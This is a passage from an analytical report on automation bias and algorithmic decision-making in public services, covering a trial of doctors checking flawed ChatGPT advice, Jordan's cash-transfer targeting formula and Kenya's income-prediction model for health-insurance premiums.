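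Experts then reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert about what an officer had recorded. They rated about 92% of the alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Since nearly all of the advice was sound, the officers' usual mistake was probably following too little of it. Acting on an alert meant changing something the officer had already recorded, which may explain some of the difference from Lahore. Only 42 of the alerts were unsafe to some degree, so the trial provides little evidence about how the officers handled bad advice.

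### The traffic-light nudge

The LUMS researchers' next trial focused on the screen where doctors read the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is the trial's registration, written before recruitment began. It gives the design and a planned sample of 50 doctors, but no results. A nudge here is a change in how people see a choice that doesn't restrict it.

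The doctors again get six cases in 75 minutes, with errors in three of the recommendations. They do not chat with the model. A website shows everyone the same stored advice from ChatGPT, which removes differences in prompting skill. For the control group the advice is plain text. For the other group the website adds two things:

- At the top of the panel it shows ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that the model is fallible.
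- Beside each recommendation it shows a coloured signal. Three models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average sets the colour.

The signal is red if the three models' average confidence is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models are completely confident. If that accuracy is 80%, ratings of 95, 95 and 60 average about 83 and produce an orange light, despite the one low rating. The third rating would have to fall below 50 to turn the light red. The rule also compares confidence with measured accuracy, which only makes sense if a model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Overconfident models would produce too few red lights.

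The inserted errors probably make the signal look better than it would in ordinary use. A person wrote them into ChatGPT's advice, and the rater models may well detect that they don't fit the rest. The rater models may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, and one of the three comes from the same company as ChatGPT.

Doctors in this trial get wrong advice half of the time, whatever accuracy figure appears at the top of the panel. A high figure could reassure them when it is supposed to make them careful. Outside the trial, an accuracy score on standard test sets may not hold for local patients.

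If the nudged group scored higher overall, that would show that the package helped, but not which part of it did. It also would not show whether the doctors had become better at telling good advice from bad or just warier of all of it. Wariness alone would raise scores in a trial where half of the advice is wrong, but could lower them with a tool that is usually right. Separate scores for the flawed and sound cases would distinguish the two explanations. The registration plans to compare the nudge's effect across the different colours, which would partly distinguish them.

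### From doctors to administrators

The wrong-advice trial is useful to governments mainly because its conditions favoured checking. The doctors chose whether to look at the advice, had time to verify it, and answered to nobody for rejecting it. Officials often have none of these advantages, and the Polish counsellors and Serbian social workers were under pressure not to disagree with the software. People who accept a machine's errors without such pressure are unlikely to accept fewer under it.

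Doctors also have years of training in the subject the AI advises them on. A junior official reviewing a chatbot's draft of a procurement rule may have very little to compare it with. The mammogram results suggest that this official would catch fewer errors. But a weak reviewer may also lose little by deferring, so the loss in a ministry could differ in size from the loss in Lahore.

The larger difference is that the Lahore researchers knew the right answers, so they could write the errors, count how many doctors fell for them and measure the damage. Nobody has such answers for whether a country should subsidise fertiliser or how strictly it should regulate lenders. The traffic light would not work there either, because its red threshold depends on measured accuracy, and no test set exists to measure it. Three models might all be confident in a policy because they learned from the same foreign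 reports. The Kenyan researchers could also find out within 14 days whether a treatment had failed, while the effects of a policy may take years to appear and have many causes.

Decisions about who receives a benefit are closer to medicine, because a surveyor with enough time can measure a household's true income or consumption. Researchers could therefore run a version of the Lahore trial on caseworkers by altering the recommendations for households whose circumstances they had already checked themselves.

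## Jordan's cash-transfer formula, financed by the World Bank

Jordan uses a formula to decide which poor households receive a monthly cash payment. The programme began in May 2019 as Takaful, and the government later renamed it the Unified Cash Transfer Program. The National Aid Fund runs the programme and selects households with a version of the proxy means test, which estimates a household's income from visible traits. The World Bank has lent Jordan much of the money for the payments and advised the Fund on how to choose recipients.

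### From application to payment

The head of a household fills in an online questionnaire, giving a national ID number, informal earnings, living expenses and the numbers of the electricity and water meters. The Fund fills in about 80% of the form itself from the National Unified Registry, which combines the records of 37 government agencies. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), an investigation by the New York rights group, describes what happens next:

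1. **Screening.** The Fund rejects households above the official poverty line and those whose head is not a Jordanian citizen or works for the state or the army. It also rejects anyone who owns a car less than five years old or a business worth 3,000 dinars (about $4,200) or more.
2. **Ranking.** A formula with 57 weighted indicators estimates the income and wealth of the remaining households. Having a woman at the head, a chronic illness, more children or a home in a region with few jobs makes a household more likely to qualify. An older car, livestock and high use of electricity and water make it less likely. If the applicant declared a higher income than the formula's estimate, the Fund uses the declared income.
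3. **Home visits.** Interviewers visit in person or by video to check the details. The Fund enters any corrections and runs the ranking again.
4. **Payment.** The Fund enrols the poorest households first and works up the list until the places run out. Families receive 40 to 136 dinars a month ($56 to $192), depending on their size and on circumstances such as disability or old age.

Until 2021 the ranking also set the size of the payment. The Fund ended this after people complained that the amounts were arbitrary and confusing. Most families collect the money through a phone wallet, which can be expensive for people far from a town. One man spent 8.5 dinars on a bus fare, shop fees and a withdrawal charge to apply for and collect a benefit of 101 dinars.

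### Who controlled the formula

The World Bank wrote in a fact sheet on the programme that Jordan's government developed the formula and has revised it several times. UNICEF, which gave technical advice, also called the programme the government's own. The loan documents suggest that the Bank was more involved. *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project*, the Bank's appraisal of a 2020 loan, records that the Bank had reviewed the method for selecting households for emergency payments and that the government had approved it. Any later change to the criteria for those payments had to satisfy the Bank.

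The Fund could and did change the weights. During the pandemic it adjusted the asset thresholds and the value it assigned to informal income, and it told Human Rights Watch that the indicators and weights were "constantly changing". It sent major revisions to its board.

The loans gave the Fund a financial reason to revise the formula and extend it to more people. The World Bank's *Jordan Emergency Cash Transfer COVID-19 Response Project Second Additional Financing* (2022) sets out payments that Jordan would receive for meeting specific conditions, including these:

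| Condition | Payment (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| Revise the formula, based on an evaluation of the targeting | 10 |
| Apply the revised formula | 50 |
| Close the Fund's older monthly programme to new entrants | 11.3 |
| Move qualifying households from the older programme to the new one | 75 |
| Approve a timetable for ending the older programme | 23.9 |

The conditions did not fix any weight in the formula. However, the Bank itself was conducting the evaluation, with some British funding, and about $110 million depended on Jordan replacing the older programme with the one that used the formula. Under the original loan, the Bank could withhold money for any condition Jordan missed.

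The Fund explained some of the indicators to Human Rights Watch but refused to release the full list or the weights. According to the World Bank, applicants can see their score and the reasons for a rejection. But rejected applicants in the Human Rights Watch report describe receiving a message that they were "not among the poorest", and one woman lost an appeal without any explanation. The accounts may differ because the fact sheet gives figures for 2023 and most of these decisions were earlier. Even applicants who can see their score can't check how the Fund calculated it without the weights.

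The Fund's own staff had little say over the ranking. After the first phase of Takaful, the Bank evaluated the process, and the Fund then dropped desk reviews of applications by its headquarters staff. The World Bank explained that verification would from then on rely on government records and visits by outside contractors. In its fact sheet, the Bank presents the absence of human decisions in the score as a guarantee of transparency and objectivity.

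Officials could therefore correct a fact about a household but, unlike the Polish counsellors, could not override the formula's result. The complaints process that the Bank describes also deals with incorrect data, so a poor family that the formula misjudges despite accurate records has nothing to correct.

Dropping the desk review may still have been sensible if reviewers would have worsened more rankings than they corrected, but the Bank's account gives no figures for either. The home visits suggest that human judgment could also introduce errors. During a video visit, an interviewer asked one couple to point the camera at "something messy" that would show they were in need.

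### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch carried out 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023. Forty-five were with people who had applied for support, and the others included shopkeepers who help people apply, charity workers and officials. It also studied loan documents, analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups, and put its findings to the Fund and the Bank.

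Applicants, shopkeepers and one of the Fund's local employees said the website rejected any form on which spending exceeded income. Officials in Amman replied that spending could exceed income by up to about 20%. They had introduced the limit after an audit found many applicants declaring high expenses and no income. Some of those applicants may have been hiding earnings, but a family living on loans and help from relatives would report the same thing.

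Abdelhameed, a father of two, earned 250 dinars a month in an Amman coffee shop and spent about 460. He could apply only after cutting his stated expenses to match his income. Even under the officials' version of the rule, he could have declared expenses of no more than 300. Ibrahim, who had lost his job in 2018, instead declared 300 dinars of income he did not have. Ten applicants in all described changing their figures in one of these ways.

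Ibrahim's change was the riskier of the two. If the formula had estimated his family's income at, say, 180 dinars, the Fund would still have ranked the family using the 300 he declared, because it uses the declared income when that is higher. Understating the food bill was probably safer, since the formula counts only documented expenses. Applicants had no way of knowing this, and the rule, which was meant to catch false declarations, led people to misreport their income or expenses.

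Some of the indicators are also unreliable signs of wealth. Nearly everyone the researchers asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. Poor families may use more because their homes are badly insulated and their appliances are old. In the village of Burbaita, where people need cars to fetch water, one activist had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his name so that the neighbours could qualify. The Fund says about a quarter of beneficiaries own cars, so an older car does not disqualify a family, but it can still count against them.

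The formula also counts only the Jordanian members of a household, a rule the Fund confirmed. Jordanian women generally can't pass their citizenship to their children, so a woman with a Syrian husband and three children counts as a household of one. Even if selected, she would receive the minimum of 40 dinars. The rule reflects a policy about who deserves help, so better data would not change it.

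The appeals system was overloaded. The Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees working on the programme, or one for every 934 appeals. In a 2020 survey by the Fund and UNICEF, 67% of applicants did not know that the helpline existed. The World Bank recorded that the Fund had resolved 98.7% of some 83,000 earlier cases, most of them about eligibility, but did not report how many decisions changed.

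This evidence does not show how often the formula is wrong. The interviewees were not a random sample, and many were guessing why the Fund had turned them down. The limited budget also excludes poor people, even when the formula ranks them correctly. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so a perfect formula would still have rejected at least 280,000 of them. Finding the error rate would require a system audit that measured the consumption of a random sample of applicants. Such error rates exist for a comparable formula in Kenya.

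The interviews are stronger evidence of how errors arise. The Fund confirmed the spending limit, the rule on household size and the use of declared income, so these parts of the report don't depend on what applicants remembered.

### The case for the formula

The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan. It estimates that in 2021 the programme cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points and inequality by 0.7 points, more than anything else in the budget and at the lowest cost per dinar of impact. In the Bank's simulations, the formula was much better than the older monthly programme at including poor households and excluding others. Using it to allocate the older programme's places would have cut poverty and inequality by a further 0.4 points each at no extra cost.

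Takaful was also fast. The Fund opened registration for emergency payments in mid-April 2020 and had paid about 150,000 households by 10 May. A later survey found that employment had fallen by 26 percentage points among heads of recipient households, compared with 18 points in the whole population, so the money was reaching people the pandemic had hit hard.

The Fund replied that no single indicator excludes a family, except the limits on new cars and larger businesses. It also said people could apply at 68 branches and 290 registration centres as well as online.

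The Bank has good evidence that the formula beat the older programme at finding households with low consumption, but weaker evidence of how well it works in practice. Its simulations estimated which families in a 2017–18 household survey, conducted before Takaful existed, would have qualified. Those families had not adjusted their figures to get past an error message or registered their car to a neighbour. At least some of the formula's weights also seem to come from the same survey, and a formula usually performs better on the data used to build it than on new cases.

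The older programme also had a different purpose. It supported households headed by women whether or not they were poor, and these households made up 61% of its beneficiaries, compared with 4% under Takaful. The gap is partly because many poor women were already receiving the older benefits. But under a test based on consumption alone, a payment to a widow just above the poverty line is a mistake, even if the programme existed to help widows.

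Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with universal benefits for children, older people and people with disabilities. Development Pathways, a consultancy, estimated the cost at 280 million dinars in the first year, or just under 1% of GDP, rising to slightly over 2% by 2035. The Fund's cash-transfer budget in 2023 was 240 million dinars, or 0.7% of GDP. Universal benefits would avoid ranking errors but spread a similar budget over many more people, so poor families who now receive payments could get less. The Bank's simulations compared the formula with the older programme, not with universal benefits.

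### What has changed since 2023

When the report came out in June 2023, Jordan and the Bank were already revising the formula and planned to release the new version in July, according to WTOP's *Rights group* (2023), an Associated Press story. The Bank also expected to publish the results of its evaluation that month. Its later fact sheet mentions several rounds of improvement to the formula but gives no exclusion or inclusion error rate.

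Neither side has changed its position on the principle much. In a letter to the directors of the Bank and the International Monetary Fund, Human Rights Watch (2024) objected that the Bank still promoted narrowly targeted programmes despite acknowledging large exclusion errors. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) presents the programme as best practice for the region.

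Jordan is one of many countries taking this approach. The number of countries running social registries, the databases that usually feed these formulas, rose from 23 to 60 between 2013 and 2022. Human Rights Watch found that eight of the Bank's ten borrowers in the Middle East and North Africa had taken loans to build or improve such systems. In Tunisia, the Bank was paying for machine learning to improve targeting and detect fraud. It is unclear whether Jordan's formula uses machine learning.

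Jordan has also continued to need outside money. In 2020 the government could budget only 45 million dinars for Takaful, 20 million short of what it needed, and a World Bank loan covered that year's payments to all 55,000 households. The Bank expected Jordan to pay the full cost after 2023, but the World Bank's *Resilient and Sustainable Social Protection Program (RSSP)* (2025) provides a further $400 million to expand and reform social assistance. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the Bank had paid out $111 million and rated progress satisfactory. A new social registry had been delayed from the end of 2025 to June 2026.

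### Trust, loan conditions or a considered choice

The Intercept's *Algorithm Used in Jordanian World Bank Aid Program Stiffs the Poorest* (2023) suggests that officials may have relied on the formula because they trusted it too much, and compares faith in automated welfare to the way people accept nonsense from ChatGPT. Its example is the government's explanation that the method sorts poor households into ten layers of 100 sub-layers each, which gives 1,000 "readings". Two outside researchers told Human Rights Watch that the technical description made no sense or was deliberately obscure.

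It may mean only that the Fund divides its ranking into 1,000 bands, which is possible however inaccurate the ranking is. An official who took the number of bands as proof of accuracy would be showing automation bias. But a written statement to a rights group is poor evidence of what officials believe, and their conduct suggests some doubt, since they stopped using the score to set payments, changed the thresholds and sent interviewers to check the data.

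The loan conditions explain more, but not everything, because the government had approved a plan to merge its cash programmes into a new one in May 2018, two years before the emergency loan. The Bank was already supporting the reform around then, so it is hard to know whose idea the formula was. By 2022 the conditions had made it expensive to change course. Jordan could earn $60 million by improving the formula, but it would have put about $110 million at risk if it had decided the older programme was better.

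Jordan's original choice of the formula seems best explained as a considered judgment. The country had too little money for everyone who qualified and had struggled to verify incomes, and by the Bank's figures the formula was better than what it replaced. The formula also had political appeal. In a 2022 report that Human Rights Watch quotes, the Bank observed that many finance and planning ministries like such formulas because they prevent patronage and protect the ministry's reputation.

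A judgment like that needs checking once the system is running, and Jordan relied heavily on the World Bank for this. The Bank financed the payments, advised on the formula, ran the simulations and carried out the evaluation. That is no reason to think its results are wrong, but Jordan had a financial interest in accepting them. The government holds the survey data the Bank used, so its own statisticians could repeat the test and add a sample of recent applicants. Outside researchers would need the survey data and the formula's weights, which Human Rights Watch has asked the government to publish.

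## Kenya's income-prediction model for health insurance

Kenya uses the same kind of formula as Jordan, but to collect money instead of paying it out. The Social Health Authority, which has run public health insurance since October 2024, uses a statistical model to estimate what households without a salary can afford. In May 2026 the newsrooms Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian published a reconstruction of the model, summarised in Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). They measured the model's errors against survey data, which outsiders can't yet do for Jordan's formula.

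### How the Authority sets a premium

The old insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, took contributions from salaries and let other people join for a flat KSh500 a month. By 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). A law passed that year made registration compulsory and tied contributions to income. Employers now deduct 2.75% of gross pay from salaried workers, according to Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026). Other households pay 2.75% of the income that a "means testing instrument" estimates for them, with a minimum of KSh300 a month, about $2.30. The government pays for households it classes as indigent.

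About 83% of Kenyan workers have informal jobs and no reliable record of what they earn. They fill in an online form about their homes, families and belongings, often with the help of a community health promoter, one of roughly 100,000 government volunteers. The full text of the investigation, published in The Elephant, describes a promoter it calls Grace, who asks people in the poorer parts of Nairobi what kind of toilet they use and whether they own a radio. The model then calculates their premium.

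The instrument is a proxy means test with 43 traits. It is a linear regression, which fits a weight to each trait and adds the results:

ln C = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₃x₄₃

Here C is the household's consumption per person, each x is a trait and each b is its weight. Analysts use the logarithm because a few rich households consume far more than everyone else and would otherwise dominate the fit. Adding to the logarithm multiplies the estimate in shillings, so a weight of 0.1 raises any household's estimate by about 10%. The weights come from a 2021 survey of 17,000 households, with one set for rural areas and another for towns.

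The regulations refer to income, but the model predicts consumption, the total value of the goods and services a household uses. Economists often prefer consumption because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. But a family that lives partly on loans or gifts consumes more than it earns, so even with a perfect prediction it would be charged more than 2.75% of its income. The KSh300 minimum is also more than 2.75% of income for any household with less than about KSh10,900, whatever the model predicts.

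Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) describes an illustrative family of four who grow maize in Murang'a County. Owning their home adds KSh3,287 to their estimated income, a phone adds 2,970 and electricity adds 2,139, while their iron roof subtracts 1,710. The model predicts an income of KSh18,500, but the family's actual income is 11,000, so they would pay about KSh509 a month instead of 303.

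### Why the model overcharges the poorest

A proxy means test overestimates the means of the poorest households even when the survey is accurate and everyone answers truthfully. Two families can have the same roof, toilet and radio while one consumes half as much as the other. The model gives both the same estimate, usually in between, so the poorer family pays too much and the richer one too little. The poorest households are nearly always poorer than others with the same traits.

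The size of this error depends on R², the share of the variation in log consumption that the model accounts for. Let y be a household's true log consumption, ŷ the model's prediction and e the error, so that y = ŷ + e. Least squares, the method that sets the weights, leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions, because any remaining correlation would mean that better weights existed. It follows that

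Cov(ŷ, y) = Cov(ŷ, ŷ + e) = Var(ŷ).

Now plot the predictions against the true values and fit a straight line. Its slope is

Cov(ŷ, y) / Var(y) = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = R².

Predictions are therefore, on average, only R² times as far from the mean as true values are. If a household's income is d log units below the mean, the model places it only R² × d below, so its predicted income is too high by a factor of e^((1 − R²)d).

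Lighthouse Reports' reconstruction has an R² of 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. The table applies these values to households one log unit below and above mean log consumption. It gives consumption as a percentage of a typical household's (one at that mean) and ignores the KSh300 minimum.

| True consumption | Rural estimate | Rural premium, share of true consumption | Urban estimate | Urban premium, share of true consumption |
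|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 63% | 4.7% | 52% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 2.75% | 100% | 2.75% |
| 272% | 158% | 1.6% | 193% | 2.0% |

The model predicts that the poor rural household is about 1.7 times as rich as it is, and the household's premium is nearly three times as large a share of its consumption as the rich household's is. Under the law, everyone was supposed to pay the same share. These are averages, so individual households may do better or worse.

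The same mathematics explains why the model misses a larger share of the poor when the poverty line is lower. Predictions are less spread out than true consumption, with a standard deviation √R² times as large, or 0.68 times in rural areas. If log consumption follows a bell curve, only about 16% of rural predictions fall below the 25th percentile of true rural consumption. Even if every household in that 16% were among the poorest quarter, the model would miss more than a third of that quarter.

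Lowering everyone's estimate would help the poor but cost a lot. To charge the rural household in the top row correctly, the Authority would have to multiply every rural estimate by 0.58. That would cut premiums by 42% for all rural households above the minimum, including rich ones that already pay too little. Better predictors would raise R² and shrink the problem, but no adjustment to a model with these traits can remove it.

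### What the reconstruction found

The government published the formula in the official gazette in March 2024 without listing the traits. In August 2025 Africa Uncensored asked the Authority for the formula, the variables and the weights under Kenya's access-to-information law. After getting no answer, it complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered the Authority to respond. In November 2025 the Authority sent a ten-page document that gave the formula and the variables and confirmed which survey it had used, but left out the weights.

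That was enough to rebuild the model, because anyone using the same data, variables and method should get nearly the same weights. The reporters obtained the survey from Kenya's statistics bureau and split it into rural and urban households. They fitted a regression to 80% of each group and tested it on the other 20%. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work.

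| Households | Result in the reconstruction |
|---|---|
| Poorest group | 16% predicted correctly, 80% too high |
| Poorest 25% | More than half placed above this group |
| Poorest 40% | 39% placed above this group |
| Wealthiest group | More than 60% predicted too low |

The third row is the exclusion error at roughly the national poverty line. The model misses about four in ten poor households, much better than the 60% that a lottery would miss if it labelled 40% of households poor. Lighthouse Reports cites an Australian-funded study that found exclusion errors of 44% to 71% for similar formulas in four countries, so Kenya's model does not look unusually bad for its type.

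The 80% figure covers only the poorest group, but People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026) reported the investigation as finding that 80% to 90% of people would pay too much.

Poor households that do not look poor fare worst under the model. It is more likely to fail to identify a family as poor if the family has electricity, lives in a richer county, consists mostly of women or has a head who finished secondary school. For example, an elderly farmer and his wife in the survey, who live in Murang'a, drink rainwater and sometimes skip meals. The model overestimates their income partly because they have a covered toilet and a radio and the head of the household spent a year at vocational school. As a result, they would have to pay more than 2.5 times what they should.

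The reporters did not have the Authority's own model, which may include steps missing from the document, such as a final adjustment to the estimates. They tested the reconstruction on survey answers, whereas real applicants describe themselves online and may make mistakes or lie. The Authority told the reporters that it tries to fill in some answers from government databases. The reporters did not compare the formula with other ways of setting premiums, so their results can't show whether Kenya should have used another method.

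Survey errors may also exaggerate the overcharging. Some households are probably in the poorest group because they forgot to report some of their spending, and the model's higher estimate may be closer to the truth for them. Even with a perfect survey, some overcharging would remain because the method itself causes it.

### IDinsight's warning and its proposed repair

The Authority had heard most of this before launch. It had hired IDinsight, an international data consultancy, to evaluate the model, and received the final report at the end of September 2024, days before the scheme began. In the report, which the reporters obtained, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey data, gathered in 2020, included too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and Kenya had since been through several economic shocks. IDinsight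 warned that without new training data the model was "highly likely to miscalculate" what households could pay.

No new national survey existed, so IDinsight recommended reducing the damage and giving people a way to contest their premiums. It also proposed a redesign in which one model would sort households into low, middle and high income, and further models would place each household in a narrower band. Fixed rules would override some results. For example, any household whose head was retired, out of work or a housewife would go into the KSh5,000 to 10,000 band and pay the minimum premium.

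IDinsight had collected some survey data and estimated that the redesign would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. It did not guarantee an overall improvement, and it said it could not give accuracy figures without current national data.

The reporters also built the redesigned version and found that it did worse, putting 47% of low-income households in the correct band, compared with 54% for the original. Some households that should have paid KSh300 would have paid KSh800 or more.

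This test also has a weakness, because the reporters scored both versions on the 2021 survey, which IDinsight had said was outdated and included too few poor households. A redesign meant for the Kenya of 2024 could score worse on that survey and still do better in practice. IDinsight was right about the original model's problems, but it had no national data to show that its redesign would do better, and the only public comparison favours the original.

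A ministry that relied entirely on its outside auditor would therefore have replaced the model with one that was probably no better. Checking this required the survey, the two designs and people who could run regressions. Kenya's statistics bureau held the data, so the state could have run the test before launch, but only if someone had allowed time for it.

It is unclear which version of the model has been used to set premiums. IDinsight handed over its code in September 2024 and left it to the Authority and Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, to put it into use. Neither would tell the reporters whether they had done so. The document the Authority sent in November 2025 described the original model.

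### The Authority's defence

The Authority responded to the investigation in a statement on 6 May 2026. Its main figure was that 92% of the informal households it has assessed pay KSh850 a month or less (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). Of all assessed households, 45% pay between KSh300 and 500, 47% between 501 and 850, 7.1% between 1,001 and 3,499, and 0.4% more than 3,500. The Authority presented these figures as proof that the tool does not force households into high payments.

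These figures cover only the model's predictions, so they can't show whether those predictions match what households earn. For example, a family that should pay the minimum but pays KSh800 counts towards the 92%. A premium of KSh850 corresponds to an estimated income of about KSh30,900 a month.

Peris Nduta washes other people's clothes near the Dandora rubbish dump in Nairobi and has four children. She registered after a fall broke her leg and expected to pay the minimum, but the system set her premium at KSh650 a month. The hospital required a full year's premium, KSh7,800, before it would operate. Her friends raised less than half, and she went home and waited another week for the operation. She has not been able to pay the premium since.

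The Authority's comparison with the old insurer is a better argument. Under the old rules, somebody earning KSh10,000 a month paid 5% of it, while somebody earning a million paid 0.17%. Even with the errors in the reconstruction, the new scheme is much less regressive. A household with KSh10,000 whose income the model overestimates by a factor of 1.7 would pay about KSh470, slightly less than the old flat rate of KSh500. But the Authority's own figures show that more than half of the informal households it has assessed pay over KSh500, which is more than the old scheme charged them. Some can afford it. Informal workers must also now register, whereas joining the old scheme was voluntary.

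According to Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*, the Authority also argued that Colombia and Indonesia use similar tests to identify poor households, that members can pay in instalments under a plan called Lipa SHA Pole Pole, and that anyone who thinks their premium is wrong can ask for a review. It acknowledged that no model is flawless and promised simpler and quicker appeals.

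Colombia and Indonesia use their tests to decide who gets help, while Kenya uses its model to set premiums for nearly every household outside salaried work. A formula that selects recipients only has to place households on the correct side of a cutoff, so it can overestimate a very poor family's income by half and still include them. Kenya's model has to get the amount right, because any error in the estimate changes the premium.

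### Who built the model

The method, a proxy means test, came from abroad. Margaret Grosh, an American economist at the World Bank, helped to formalise it in the 1990s, and the Bank has promoted it widely since. In 2023 David Khaoya, a health economist, helped design the tool while working for Palladium, a consultancy that advised Kenya's health ministry with funding from the American aid agency USAID.

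Much of the rest was Kenyan. The data came from the national statistics bureau, and the health ministry led the work. In a statement carried by Nairobi Leo, the Authority said the tool "was not developed in isolation" and listed universities and research institutions among those consulted. Safaricom helped run it. The ministry could reject the advice it received and, according to the reporters, did so several times.

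*Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025), a public paper also by Khaoya, set out to design a proxy means test for the ministry to use in subsidising insurance. Its abstract gives much lower error rates than the reconstruction, with an exclusion error of 25.9% for the poorest 40% of households and 2.7% for the poorest 25%. The second figure is surprising, since the poorest are normally the hardest to identify, and the two studies may have defined their errors differently. The paper can't settle the question because Ng'ang'a and Khaoya withdrew it in May 2026, with a notice that gives no reason.

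Kenya's tool is therefore an imported AI adviser in method and partly in design. Even so, one source told the reporters that the World Bank and the International Labour Organization had warned that the model would struggle with irregular earnings. A former UN employee confirmed that the UN had advised against using the system as it stood. The Bank paid for and defended the formula in Jordan but apparently urged caution in Kenya, so foreign involvement alone does not predict whether a government hears about a tool's faults.

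### Over-trust or a decision to go ahead

Khaoya's account suggests that officials knew the model was inaccurate, so they are not a clear example of automation bias. He told the reporters that the designers understood that the formula would misjudge both rich and poor households and had to choose which errors to reduce. They could protect poor households from overcharging but undercharge rich ones, or assess the rich correctly but overcharge more of the poor. He said the government chose the second option.

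A rich household that pays too little "will never own up", Khaoya said, whereas a poor household that pays too much has a reason to appeal. On this view, the appeals process was part of the model's design because it would correct the errors the government had chosen to accept.

The government's plan only works if poor people appeal and win. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while she was pregnant, used the automated appeal line and got a refusal with no reason. Someone who washes clothes for a living may not have the time or confidence to contest a government estimate, and without the weights nobody can show where the calculation went wrong. The Authority does not seem to have published how many people appeal or how many succeed. One refusal is weak evidence about the process, but the government should have to show that appeals work, since its plan depended on them.

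Other accounts also point to a deliberate choice. One insider described resistance within the health ministry and pressure from "a very high place" to go ahead, and said the system was "bulldozed through". An engineer who worked on the model recalled that when revenue projections came in, the government asked whether the model could have a "higher yield". By asking this, the government was treating the model as a way to raise money rather than simply trusting its estimates.

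Most of these sources are anonymous, and the Authority did not answer the reporters' questions. IDinsight's final report also arrived too late for a redesign without a delay, but the schedule was a choice. According to a report held by the library of the Parliament of Kenya, the Authority had not yet bought its digital platform or carried out any means testing when the regulations were reviewed for that report.

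Going ahead with a flawed model may have been reasonable, because Kenya had already had problems when it relied more on local judgment. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) examines an earlier programme that gave free insurance to poor households and left counties to find them. Some counties used a proxy means test and others relied on community leaders. Chiefs, members of parliament and other politicians influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. The programme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48% completed biometric registration, and many did not know they were enrolled. The paper recommends using a standard electronic test and having communities verify the results.

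Kenya followed the first half of that advice. Grace sees the homes of the people she registers and can tell when a premium is absurd, but the accounts of the system describe no way for her to influence it. Letting promoters change premiums would have risks, since the earlier programme's local volunteers worked under political pressure. A cautious version would let them flag a premium for review but not change it.

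Some over-trust may have occurred elsewhere. The gazette published the formula in mathematical notation that Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, said might as well have been "written in ancient Egyptian". He did not think anyone had paid attention to it. This failure to check the formula seems to reflect inability more than faith in machines. The Authority's use of the 92% figure is closer to automation bias, because it offers the model's output as evidence that the model is fair. We cannot tell from a press statement whether officials believe that argument or only find it convenient. Lishenga favours the second explanation and calls the model "a great tool for helping the government run away from responsibility".

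The evidence best fits the explanation that Kenya knowingly accepted the model's errors, which also explains why more expertise would not have been enough. Kenya already had economists who understood the flaw, consultants who documented it and officials who objected. But it lacked recent data on poor households, and the people who understood the problem could not delay the launch.

### The scheme in late 2026

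President William Ruto told parliament on 18 November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered with the Authority. He described a small-scale farmer who paid KSh840 a month and received a kidney transplant that cost the scheme KSh966,000. Africa Check pointed out that registering is different from having active cover. In its report for the period to 31 March 2026, the Authority counted 16.8 million principal members (12.6 million in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector) but only 4.78 million active contributors.

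Employers deduct contributions from salaries, so most formal members are probably paying. If all of them are, fewer than 5% of informal members are paying. The real share may be higher, because the report did not list formal and informal contributors separately. Informal members may not be paying because they are overcharged, but they may also distrust the scheme, have no spare cash or prefer to wait until they are ill. Few informal workers paid under the old insurer either.

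In the most recent court ruling, the High Court struck down a 2% fee deducted from the scheme to pay for its digital system, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported on 24 November. The judge found that the government had not consulted the public properly and gave it 120 days to do so. The ruling did not change the premiums or concern the means test.

In its May statement the Authority said it would keep refining the tool as registration produced more data. Registration data alone can't fix the overcharging, because they record things like roofs and radios but not household consumption. To update the weights or measure the current errors, the Authority would need a new consumption survey that includes enough poor households. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have published the weights, an error rate or a revised model.

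## Togo's phone-data targeting, built and tested by outside researchers

In 2020, Togo, a West African country of about eight million people, used a foreign-built model more complicated than Kenya's to choose who would receive emergency cash. The researchers who built it published its error rates themselves, whereas in Kenya reporters had to rebuild the government's model before the public could learn how often it was wrong.

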